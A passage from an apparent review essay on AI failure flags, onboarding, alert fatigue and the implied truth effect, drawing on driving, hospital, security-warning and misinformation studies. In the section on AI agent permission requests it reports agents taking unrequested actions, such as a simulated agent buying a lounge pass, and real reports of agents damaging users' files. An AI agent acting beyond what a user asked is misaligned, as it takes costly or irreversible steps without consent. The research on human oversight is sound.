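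Since the information was the same, the researchers can attribute the difference to how and when people received it. People may apply a lesson more easily if they learned it in a similar situation. The better performance might also reflect the more general caution that Boelhouwer and colleagues found. Counting needless take-overs would help distinguish these explanations. With 16 people in each group, the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

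Neither driving study tested permanent flags. Drivers in both final tests had to rely on memory, so the results are about how to deliver onboarding. They suggest that a carmaker should spread its lessons over the first few drives instead of putting everything in a brochure, but they don't show whether it should keep a fog alert after the lessons end.

### A course compared with dashboard alerts

Ebadi (2020), in *Improving Drivers’ Behaviour When Partial Driving Automation Fails*, tested alerts and training in separate simulator experiments. In the experiment on alerts, 42 people drove with one of three dashboards. The first had only a light to show that the automation was on. The second also alerted drivers when they needed to take control. The third added an early notice of what was coming, such as a curve or an object in the road. Drivers took control an average of 1.5 seconds before the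 hazard with the first dashboard, 4.1 seconds with the second and 6.4 seconds with the third.

The experiment on training had 36 participants. Some took a computer course in which they looked at road scenes and decided whether to take over. If they got one wrong, they read an explanation and tried again, up to three times. Others read extracts from an owner's manual, and the rest took an unrelated course on features such as parking sensors.

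| Training | Hazards where drivers took over in time | Average time before the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Computer course | 92% | 7.1 seconds |
| Owner's manual | 27% | 1.9 seconds |
| Unrelated course | 24% | 1.8 seconds |

Both experiments included a merge, a curve and an intersection. Drivers who had taken the computer course took over in these situations about as often as drivers with the most informative dashboard, and usually earlier. Ebadi did not test this comparison statistically, because she ran the experiments a year apart with different sets of scenarios. She also points out that people drove immediately after the course and might not remember it as well in real life. The training had a further advantage because the course covered the same kinds of situations as the test.

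An experiment can only show how one particular form of onboarding compares with one particular flag. The gap between the computer course and the manual was far larger than any gap between the course and the alerts. Comparing the alerts with the manual would suggest that flags are much better than onboarding, while comparing the plainest take-over message with the computer course could suggest the opposite.

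Ebadi turned to training because cars can't detect many hazards and so can't warn drivers of them. A pedestrian hidden behind a parked truck may trigger no alert, however good the dashboard is, but a driver who has learned that the car's cameras can't see behind trucks could still slow down.

Training can also help people understand alerts. Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation*, showed 80 people videos of a Mercedes-Benz with either a simple or a complex instrument display. Half received an introduction to the display beforehand, which made them better at recognising when the lane-centring system had temporarily stopped working and at understanding why. The introduction did not help them recognise when the cruise control had failed to detect the car in front, and the choice of display made no difference to this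 either.

This study varied training and display in the same experiment, which is the right design for finding out how onboarding and flags work together. However, both displays showed system status and were not designed to flag failures. Participants watched videos and answered questions, so the study measured their understanding, not whether they would have taken over.

### Newer language models

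Better language models may have fewer failure regions than GPT-3.5. Stringham and colleagues used 4,900 school mathematics problems to look for weak skills, defined as those where a model got at least a third of the problems wrong. GPT-3.5 had five weak skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, which is newer but also now old, had one, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors.

Onboarding becomes simpler as a model improves, because one weak skill is easier to teach than five. But even if every user remembered and applied the lesson perfectly, they would catch only about a ninth of GPT-4o's errors on these problems, and a flag for the same skill would help them catch no more than that.

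Some research on language models has tested training alone. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o, but for one group the researchers had inserted serious errors into its suggestions. About 70% of the doctors consulted it, and those who received the flawed suggestions did significantly worse, so the course did not fully protect them. It may still have reduced the harm, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison. The course also covered AI in general rather than GPT-4o's failure regions.

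A study in Blanchard and colleagues' review supports the same conclusion. It tested "inoculation", a short lesson meant to prepare people for misinformation. The lesson lowered people's general trust in AI as a source of information, but specific false statements from the AI influenced their reasoning as much as before. Developers who judge onboarding by how sceptical users say they are could mistake a lesson like this for a success.

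### What a better comparison would need

A full comparison needs four groups: people with no help, with onboarding, with flags and with both. Mozannar and colleagues tested these combinations, but everyone also read the card, so their results show only roughly whether the two methods' benefits add up. On the photos, lessons alone added 5.4 points and recommendations alone added 4.2. If the benefits had added up, people with both would have scored about 87%, but they scored 79.9%. On the exam questions, the same calculation gives 69.2%, and people with both scored 73.7%.

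The combination therefore did worse than the sum of the two methods' separate effects on one task and better on the other. The shortfall on the photos is larger than chance would usually produce, but nobody had planned to test it, and it may depend on whatever made people press "Use AI" so often. A developer can't infer from these results that flags will make good onboarding less effective, or that onboarding will make flags work.

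A larger experiment could settle some of this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

*n* = 16*σ*² / *δ*²

In the photo task, the standard deviation of people's scores, a measure of how much they vary, was about 11 points. With 50 people in each group, Mozannar and colleagues could reliably detect differences of about 6 points or more. Detecting a 3-point difference would take about 215 people in each group. If the true difference between lessons and recommendations is the 1.2 points they observed, detecting it would take more than 1,300 people in each group, and few developers would care about a difference that small.

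In Mozannar and colleagues' experiments, the same formula defined the regions and triggered the recommendations, so a recommendation appeared for every case in a region. Real flags will miss some of these cases. An experiment should therefore leave out some flags on purpose and report accuracy separately for flagged cases, missed cases and cases outside the region. Recruiting more participants would not make up for missing conditions like these. The experiment should also count both unsafe reliance and needless rejection, since the tutored drivers in Boelhouwer and colleagues' study did better on one and worse on the other.

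The experiment would also have to run for months. A second test after an interval would show how much people had forgotten from onboarding. A single later test would not be enough for flags, because people would have to work with them the whole time, including all the false alarms. In the photo task, the 50 people who saw recommendations without lessons judged a few dozen photos at most, too few to show whether they would have kept reading the messages.

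## Why users stop responding to flags

Experiments on failure flags have been short, but researchers have followed other alerts for weeks or years, including drug-safety alerts in hospitals and security warnings on phones. AI companies have also begun to publish figures on how often users approve an AI agent's proposed actions. Compliance with alerts is often low in these settings and can fall quickly.

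### Three causes of alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is a falling response to alerts as their number, repetition or irrelevance grows. It has at least three causes.

Habituation means that people automatically pay less attention to something they see repeatedly. A driver who has seen the same amber fog message 50 times may no longer take in the words, even if the message was right every time. Changing how the message looks or sounds may help.

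Learned disbelief means that the driver reads the flag but expects it to be wrong, because most earlier flags were. She needs a more accurate flag, or evidence that the flag is right more often than she thinks, and a new colour won't change her mind.

An overloaded user notices the flag and believes it but has no time to act on it. Overload is less likely with a single fog warning than with the dozens of alerts a doctor may see in a morning. Overloaded users need fewer flags or quicker checks.

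False alarms contribute to all three causes, because each one repeats the flag, gives the user another reason to doubt it and takes up more of their time. Developers therefore can't tell from a fall in compliance alone which cause is responsible. They could look for clues by changing a flag's appearance for some users, or by comparing compliance on quiet and busy days.

### When ignoring a flag is reasonable

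Checking a flag is worthwhile if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *K*

Here *p* is the flag's positive predictive value, *r* is the chance that a check catches the error, *L* is the loss from a missed error and *K* is the effort a check takes.

In the earlier worked example, about 33% of flags fell on AI errors. Suppose a check takes five minutes and catches 80% of errors. If a missed error takes 15 minutes to fix later, each check saves about four minutes on average (0.33 × 0.8 × 15). That is less than the five minutes the check takes, so the user should ignore the flags. If a missed error takes two hours to fix, each check saves about 32 minutes on average, so the user should check every flag.

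The person who checks a flag may not be the one harmed by a missed error. A doctor who ignores an alert saves a minute, while the patient bears the risk. Ignoring flags can therefore benefit the user even when it does more harm than good overall.

People also tend to respond to an alert about as often as it is right, which is called probability matching. A user who does this would check about a third of the flags in the example. But if the flags all look alike and checking is worthwhile, she should check all of them, and she loses two thirds of the benefit by checking only a third.

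Users have to judge how accurate flags are from experience, and the first few can mislead them. If a third of flags are right, about 13% of users will see only false alarms in their first five flags. For a rare failure region, where only 14% of flags are right, the figure is 47%. A user who then stops checking will not find out when later flags are right.

*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from devices that monitor patients. The effects were mainly negative in 30 studies and positive in 14. When many alerts were false or unhelpful, hospital staff ignored alarms that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and some switched alarms off.

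Asking users whether they feel tired of alerts may not reveal that they don't rely on them. One participant in the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there".

### Drug-safety alerts

Prescribing software often shows an alert when a doctor prescribes two drugs that may be harmful together, and the doctor can override it. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of these alerts and found a pooled override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%), with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier review of 16 articles, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found a rate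 of 90%, which remained high even after changes that greatly reduced the number of alerts.

Many of these overrides may be correct. According to *Managing Drug Interaction Alerts*, a trade press article, fewer than 10% of flagged interactions have observable effects. The share of overrides that were inappropriate is a more useful figure, but O'Sullivan and colleagues found that it ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Only five of the 44 studies measured what happened to patients, so the high override rate is weak evidence of how much harm overrides cause.

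Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for why clinicians override alerts. One was that clinicians have too much information to sort through, including many alerts that tell them nothing new. The other was that each alert loses its effect with time. The researchers used records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York between 2010 and mid-2013. Each year, a typical clinician received nearly 1,000 drug alerts and about 4,200 reminders about things such as vaccines or cancer screening. Clinicians typically accepted about 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

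Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. At that rate, two more would roughly halve acceptance. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The number of visits made no clear difference, so being busy did not by itself seem to make clinicians ignore reminders.

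Ancker and colleagues tracked six new reminders for at least six months to see whether acceptance would fall over time. It peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccine reminder, probably because patients seen later in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere.

These results favour overload, but they don't rule out habituation. The clinicians were already seeing thousands of alerts a year and may have been ignoring anything that looked like an alert before the new reminders arrived. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study of a different alert, used to prompt doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, in which responses fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Their own data can't separate overload from disbelief either, because a repeated reminder both takes up clinicians' time and leads them to expect nothing useful.

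Nurse practitioners were over four times as likely as doctors to accept drug alerts. Ancker and colleagues suggest this may be because nurse practitioners have less training in pharmacology. AI users may likewise find a failure flag more useful if they know less about the subject.

Compliance doesn't always fall. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers an alert about common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they process these drugs. Clinicians accepted 60% of the alerts in both 2020 and 2024, and a slightly higher share in the years between. There were only 2,361 alerts in total, and each concerned a specific fact about the patient that the clinician might not have known.

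Clinicians overrode 60% of alerts for patients whose records showed they had already taken one of these painkillers, but only about 4% of alerts for other patients. They may have reasoned that a patient who had taken the drug without trouble could take it again. Such overrides could be right or wrong, but they don't seem to come from failing to notice the alert.

### Security warnings

The clearest evidence of habituation comes from Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. They first showed images of security warnings to 15 people in a brain scanner. Each warning appeared four times a day for five consecutive days. Some warnings always looked the same, while others changed colour, gained a symbol, or moved when they appeared.

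Brain activity in areas that process images fell as the warnings repeated, and people's eyes paused on them less often. The number of pauses fell by about 0.25 with each repetition, or 0.76 by the fourth showing, and rose by about 0.37 by the next day. This recovery made up only about half of the loss, so attention still declined over the week, though more slowly for the warnings that changed.

The second experiment measured the behavior of 102 students, who installed and rated apps on their own phones for three weeks. Before each installation, they saw a list of the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told them to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos, and had checked that they knew which four.

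At first, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%, while those who saw changing designs rejected 76%. Both groups saw the same mix of risky and safe requests, so the 21-point gap is probably due to habituation. The 11-point fall in the group with changing designs may have other causes. For example, students who installed a risky app came to no harm, which could have taught them that the warnings didn't matter.

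Students saw fewer than five of these lists a day, so even a few alerts a day can be enough to cause habituation. Their odds of rejecting a risky app were about 2.2 times higher after a break of at least a day, though this estimate is imprecise. If failure flags work the same way, a driver who sees one fog warning a month may habituate very little, while someone who sees a flag on every tenth chatbot answer could habituate within days.

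Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025) reports three experiments in which people who had become used to ordinary notifications paid less attention to security warnings they had never seen before.

According to *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), people who get used to routine notices can start to ignore warnings too, even when they can consciously tell the two apart. Giving warnings a distinct appearance or a different way of responding reduces this effect. A failure flag should therefore not look like a routine notice about a software update.

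### Permission requests from AI agents

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs commands and changes files for the user. Originally, it asked for approval before each of these actions by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe, and the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

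In a better test, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command that they should have rejected. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, so the requests offered little protection. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. The testers may also have taken less care than they would with their own files.

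Other research suggests that many users approve requests just to get rid of them. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 agent users said they read requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request showed a command but not how it would affect the user's files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

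Unlike failure flags, these requests appear because the agent is about to take a certain type of action, whether or not it tends to get that action wrong. Their positive predictive value is therefore likely to be very low. They also stop the agent until the user responds, whereas a user can often carry on working without responding to a flag. Developers therefore can't infer from the 97% approval rate how often people would ignore a well-targeted flag.

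But more accurate requests may not be enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to decide whether to approve each action. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight safe actions and passed the other ten to the user. A third group set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action.

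| Who decided | Requests per person | Share that were for unwanted actions | Unwanted actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, every time | 18.0 | 39% | 40% |
| AI model, then user | 10.0 | 70% | 46% |
| User's own rules, then user | 10.9 | 52% | 67% |

People who saw fewer and better-targeted requests did not reject more of the unwanted actions. But the task took only about 11 minutes, which left little time for people to tire or to learn how accurate the requests were. Some may also have liked the extra actions. In every group, at least 84% of the people asked about an unrequested call to the airport approved it. The third group is harder to compare with the others because Yan added participants to it after the random assignment and its members saw only the requests that their own rules let through.

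### Raising the threshold

Whether a stricter threshold catches more errors depends on how much time users have. The table returns to the 1,000 cases in the earlier worked example and again assumes that a check catches 80% of errors:

| Threshold | Flags | Errors caught if the user checks every flag | Errors caught if she has time for 60 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 94 | 29 | 18 |
| Original | 169 | 45 | 16 |
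| Loose | 275 | 52 | 11 |

The strict threshold is a poor choice for a user with enough time to check every flag, because she catches 16 fewer errors than with the original threshold. An overloaded user does only slightly better with it, catching two more errors because a larger share of her 60 checks falls on real ones.

Developers can also misread the results of removing alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of drug alerts before the hospital removed irrelevant ones, and 86% afterwards. Acceptance doubled from 7% to 14%, but this could happen without anyone becoming more attentive. If pharmacists accept 70 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital removes 500 that they always override, they will accept 70 of the remaining 500, which is 14%. Developers should therefore count how many errors users catch, as well as the share of flags they accept.

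Developers can sometimes remove an agent's permission requests by limiting the damage its errors can do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, cut permission requests by 84%. This helps only if the sandbox is set up correctly, and there is no obvious way to contain the harm from a wrong diagnosis like this.

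### Severity tiers

Another remedy is to make flags more forceful when an error would be more serious. This fits the earlier formula, since a flag with a low positive predictive value can still be worth checking if a missed error would be very harmful.

*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital that sorted prescription alerts into three levels. The system counted a prescription as intercepted if the alert stopped it from going through:

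| Level | Alerts | Intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

The tiers covered different kinds of mistake, and mandatory alerts may have been harder to dismiss, so the table can't show how much the tiers improved attention. Doctors disregarded more than 51,000 lowest-tier reminders. If 2% of those had pointed to harmful mistakes, about 1,000 would have gone through. Moving a flag to the lowest tier may catch few more errors than removing it, and the flag still adds to the clutter that users learn to ignore.

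The evidence for tiers is also narrow. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* notes that only single-site studies have shown them to be feasible.

### Flags only for users who over-rely

A flag doesn't help someone who would have checked the case anyway. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested cues that appeared only when a person seemed to be relying on an AI too much. Participants flew a simulated drone over roads to look for potholes, and they could let the drone inspect each photo or inspect it themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather but only 50% in bad weather, when people were right about 86% of the time.

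An indicator on the screen always showed how reliable the drone was. In bad weather, participants who chose automatic inspection also got a cue if they had chosen it in either of the previous two inspections. The cue was a warning sign, a sound, a cartoon drone or the message "This choice might not be a good idea."

People with only the indicator inspected 15% of photos themselves in good weather and 22% in bad weather, not a significant change. Those who also got the written message inspected 17% in good weather and 63% in bad. They were better at telling roads with potholes from roads without them, but their overall accuracy of 72% was not significantly higher than the 60% accuracy of people without cues. The analysis covered only the 116 of 194 participants who finished enough inspections, so there is some doubt about how well the method would work for everyone.

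The cues appeared less often as people changed their behaviour. In the group with the written message, 45% of people triggered a cue at the tenth inspection and 7% at the fifteenth. An ordinary flag would have kept appearing for people who no longer needed it.

However, the method can detect over-reliance only after it has begun. In this experiment, no cue could appear for the first three inspections in bad weather. Someone who left all three to the drone would make about one more error than someone who inspected them herself (3 × (0.86 − 0.50) ≈ 1.1). That may be acceptable for potholes but not for a car in fog, where the first error could be fatal.

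*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) measured people's trust in an AI over 30 problems. Participants answered science questions or, if they were doctors, diagnosed patients from written descriptions. After each problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. When the doctors disagreed with a wrong diagnosis from the AI, they switched to it 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% of the time if it was lower.

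When participants' trust was above 8, showing them reasons why the AI might be wrong reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% compared with showing none. Showing the reasons every time, rather than only when trust was high, was less helpful, and with an overconfident AI it left highly trusting people worse off than showing none. Making people wait ten seconds before deciding when their trust was high also reduced over-reliance.

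This method does not protect users with moderate trust, such as the doctors who still accepted 8% of wrong diagnoses. It is also hard to use outside an experiment. Few people would rate their trust after every answer, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not predict trust accurately from behaviour. Users at work often don't learn the right answer straight away, so their trust may also change more slowly.

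Both experiments support deciding when to show a message based on the user as well as the case. A developer could always show the most serious failure flags and show the others only to people who have recently accepted wrong answers in the same failure region.

### Retiring flags that users have learned

If a user has learned to recognise a failure region, the developer could stop flagging it for her. The evidence for this is indirect. Ancker and colleagues recommend showing clinicians fewer repeats of the same alert for the same patient. In their data, clinicians who had overridden a reminder once overrode 87.9% of later repeats, so removing 100 of those repeats would lose about 12 acceptances. Clinicians who had accepted the first reminder overrode only 51.9% of repeats, so removing 100 of those would lose about 48.

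These figures alone don't justify retiring the flags that a user ignores. She may know the failure region well, or she may have stopped reading the messages. The figures also don't show whether a user who always responds has learned the region or is relying on the flag to point it out.

A developer can measure how much a flag helps by occasionally withholding it where an error would do little harm. Suppose a user catches 70% of AI errors with the flag and 65% without it. Removing the flag would let through five more errors per 100 but spare her the interruptions. If she catches only 20% without it, removing it would let through 50 more per 100.

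The developer would need to repeat the test every few months. Once the flag is gone, the user has to rely on memory, and she may forget what she has learned, just as she might after onboarding.

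## What users do when no flag appears

When an AI flags some of its answers, this can also change how users read the answers without a flag. A chatbot user who has seen several warnings about tax law may assume that an answer without one is safe.

In the worked example, the AI is wrong in about 44 of the 831 unflagged cases, or 5.3%, compared with 10% of all 1,000 cases. An unflagged answer is therefore more likely to be correct than average, but a user who stops checking unflagged answers will miss all 44 errors.

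### Complying with a flag and relying on its absence

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes two ways of trusting a warning system, compliance and reliance. His example is a cockpit light that warns of ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. A pilot complies with the light by acting when it comes on, and relies on it by taking no precautions while it is off. Reliance in this sense is narrower than relying on an AI's advice, because the pilot is relying on the absence of a warning.

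The two responses should depend on different things. How far users comply should depend on the positive predictive value, which false alarms reduce. How far they rely on silence should depend on the share of unflagged cases in which the AI is right, called the negative predictive value, which missed failures reduce. The thresholds in the worked example show how the developer trades one against the other:

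| Threshold | Flags that fall on AI errors | AI errors among unflagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| No flags at all | | 100 of 1,000 (10.0%) |
| Strict | 38% | 64 of 906 (7.1%) |
| Original | 33% | 44 of 831 (5.3%) |
| Loose | 24% | 35 of 725 (4.8%) |

A looser threshold gives users less reason to believe a flag and slightly more reason to believe its absence.

Users find out about false alarms much more easily than about missed failures. A user who checks a flagged answer and finds it correct learns immediately that the flag was wrong. An unflagged error may come to light months later or never, so she may keep trusting unflagged answers more than she should. Experiments have also found that people whose alerts are often false tend to rely less on the absence of an alert, as well as on the alerts themselves, although a false alarm is no evidence that the system misses failures. Frequent false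 alarms may therefore have the unintended effect of keeping users watchful when no flag appears.

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking. Researchers who study it distinguish two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the aid gave no alert, as when a driver keeps their hands off the wheel in fog because no message has appeared. In a commission error, a person takes a wrong action because the aid called for it, as when a driver brakes hard on a clear road because of a false fog warning.

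A user who accepts wrong AI advice can make a commission error and an omission error at once. For example, a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis that carries no flag makes a commission error by following bad advice and an omission error by skipping a check because there was no flag. Flags are meant to prevent the commission error, but each AI error they miss gives the user a chance to make both.

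### The implied truth effect

Social media companies faced this problem before AI developers did. After the 2016 US election, Facebook began attaching the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" to some false stories. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such labels made unlabeled false headlines more believable.

They first used Bayes' rule to show that a perfectly rational reader would respond this way. Suppose half of 100 headlines are false, and the reader believes fact-checkers have looked at 40% of them and made no mistakes. She would expect 20 of the 50 false headlines to be labelled. Of the 80 without a label, 50 are true, so her confidence that an unlabelled headline is true should rise from 50% to about 63%. If she thought the fact-checkers had looked at only 4%, it would rise to just 51%.

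In the first experiment, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. Some participants saw a "disputed" label on half of the false headlines, and the rest saw no labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the label lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. But the group that saw labels rated unlabeled headlines as more accurate than the other group did, at 0.229 compared with 0.220 for false headlines and 0.542 compared with 0.530 for true ones. These differences are small, and participants may not have noticed or understood the label.

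The second experiment used a red "FALSE" stamp, which was harder to miss, on three quarters of the false headlines. The 1,568 participants said whether they would consider sharing each story. A third group also saw a "TRUE" stamp on three quarters of the true headlines.

| Headline | Share willing to post it: no stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | | 16.1% | 13.7% |
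| False, not stamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, not stamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | | | 46.0% |

When the only stamps were "FALSE" stamps, people became more willing to share false headlines that had no stamp. The instructions had told them that an unstamped headline might be either unchecked or true, but 38% said afterwards that the unstamped ones had been "checked and verified". When true headlines had stamps too, only 16% said this, and the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly.

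People in the "FALSE" group had reason to trust headlines without a stamp, since 16 of the 20 they saw were true. But the four false ones also gained credibility.

Labels of this kind reduce overall belief in false headlines only if they cover enough of those headlines. Pennycook and colleagues put the break-even point at about a third, although the accuracy ratings from their first experiment imply about a quarter. If the same break-even point applied to AI, the flags in the worked example would be well above it, since they cover 56 of the 100 errors.

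### Tests with AI output

Labels on AI-generated images have a similar side effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. Labelling only some of the AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic and lowered belief in labelled posts, even when their claims were true. CISPA, a German research centre for information security, summarises another study in which people more often believed unlabelled posts, including false ones. In both cases the label described where an image came from, but people drew conclusions about whether the story was true. Someone who sees a flag for tax law might likewise assume that an answer with no flag is reliable in ways the software never checked, such as whether a quotation is genuine.

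Experiments on marking doubtful parts of an AI's answer have mostly measured trust, so they can't show whether users missed more errors. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) compared highlighting less factual content with removing it or making it vaguer, and found that users trusted the answer more when it no longer showed that content. Readers of the remaining text can't see which claims the software rated as doubtful. Any false claim the software missed is still in the answer, with fewer doubtful claims around it.

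The closest test of how users interpret an AI's silence is *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), which studied withheld advice. In the study, 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. For each decision, they made a choice, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their minds. One group always received advice. The other group learned that the AI would give advice only when it judged that its advice would help, and twice in the middle of the task they saw "No advice available" instead. The researchers picked those two decisions at random.

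Everyone got the same kind of advice on the last two decisions. Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, 38% switched to the AI's recommendation if it had advised them on every earlier decision, compared with 53% if it had advised them on only some. Among everyone else, 73% switched after constant advice and 68% after selective advice, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

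An answer from an AI that sometimes withholds advice is a little like an answer without a flag, because in both cases the system could have signalled doubt and didn't. In this experiment the AI withheld advice at random, so the advice it did give was no more reliable as a result, yet self-rated experts accepted more of it. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to effort, because experts had fewer recommendations to weigh against their own judgement and were more open to the rest. Another possible explanation is that the comparison group also received two recommendations to switch to an alternative that was no better than the other good option, which might have made some of them less willing to accept advice. All of the advice in the experiment was sound, so accepting more of it did no harm, but users who became more accepting of a real AI's advice would also accept some of its errors.

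Users describe confidence marks as a guide to how carefully they need to check an answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who use chatbots. One said that such a mark would help decide "how much research I should put in myself". Another took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to. People make the same mistake when they assume an unstamped headline has been verified. But in an experiment with 5,151 people, confidence marks and sources had only small effects on how accurate and trustworthy an answer seemed, and these effects vanished once people learned whether the answer was correct. People were also sceptical of medical answers whatever mark they carried, so a reassuring display may do less to relax people when the stakes are high.

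### Less effort when the AI looks confident

A user who sees a confident prediction has much the same reason to relax as one who sees no flag. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) measured this effect in an online experiment. Participants judged whether statements were true or false after seeing GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each was true. They put in less effort when the estimate was close to 0% or 100%, but their own judgement became only slightly less precise, and the AI's information more than made up for the lost effort. Showing people the AI's estimate in every case they handled was better than hiding it.

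Participants gave the AI's confident estimates too little weight, and would have been right more often if they had followed them. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to people's overconfidence in their own judgement.

This is reassuring if the estimates are well calibrated, meaning that statements rated 90% likely to be true are true about 90% of the time. It is sensible for users to put less effort into such statements. But in a failure region an AI can be confident and wrong, and users would then put in less effort where care is most needed.

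### Attention signals and action signals

How much users relax may also depend on what they must do when a flag appears. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues describe an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. In some games, an AI showed players the best move at certain critical moments (action signals). In others, it marked those moments as important without suggesting a move (attention signals). Players also had some games without help.

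Action signals led players to make the better move immediately, but on later moves without a signal, players made more mistakes and took longer. Attention signals improved play on both the marked moves and later ones. Both kinds of signal were better overall than none. Attention signals gave expert players more than 70% of the benefit of action signals, but weaker players gained less from being told only that a move mattered.

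Poulidis and colleagues think that action signals reduced players' effort and interrupted their train of thought. One player said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." But some of the decline after action signals may come from harder positions, because a computer's best move can require precise follow-up moves that a person can't find. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) found that when an AI could step in only a limited number of times, advice that took account of how the person would play afterwards worked better than the best move, especially for weak and average players. Giving players the same positions without the earlier signal would show how much of the decline comes from the positions themselves.

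The flag "Check this answer against the current tax rules" works like an attention signal, and "Do not use this answer" is closer to an action signal. The chess results suggest that attention signals harm users' decisions less when no flag appears. But these results may understate the risk of not flagging an answer, because the chess signals marked important moves, not AI errors, and players without a signal had no AI move to accept and had to think of their own. A chatbot user who sees no flag already has an answer and can accept it without effort.

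Neither these games nor the Dresden driving study can show what happens when a developer removes flags that people have used for months. The later moves in the games came soon after the signals, and the driving study did not test permanent flags. A user's response probably depends on whether she knows the flags are gone. If she does, she may start checking again, as long as she still remembers how. If a sensor fails or an update disables the trigger without notice, she will keep taking a blank screen to mean that nothing is wrong. A car with a fog alert should therefore tell the driver when the alert has stopped working.

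### What silence costs in the worked example

Suppose that a user without any flags catches 30% of the AI's errors. With flags, she acts correctly on 70% of the errors that carry one, but catches only 15% of the rest because she has come to expect a warning. These rates are illustrative, since no experiment has measured them together. The last row adds alert fatigue, which halves her response to flags:

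| Situation | Caught among the 56 errors that the software flags | Caught among the other 44 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | 17 | 13 | 30 |
| Flags, equally watchful without one | 39 | 13 | 52 |
| Flags, half as watchful without one | 39 | 7 | 46 |
| Flags, half as watchful, alert fatigue | 20 | 7 | 26 |

The flags help her catch about 22 more errors, and relying on silence makes her miss about seven, so she is still well ahead. She can lose that advantage if she stops responding to flags without becoming watchful again. If she responds correctly to fewer than about 42% of flags, she catches fewer errors than she would without flags. If silence had no effect on her, the threshold would be 30%.

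More generally, flags increase the number of errors caught if

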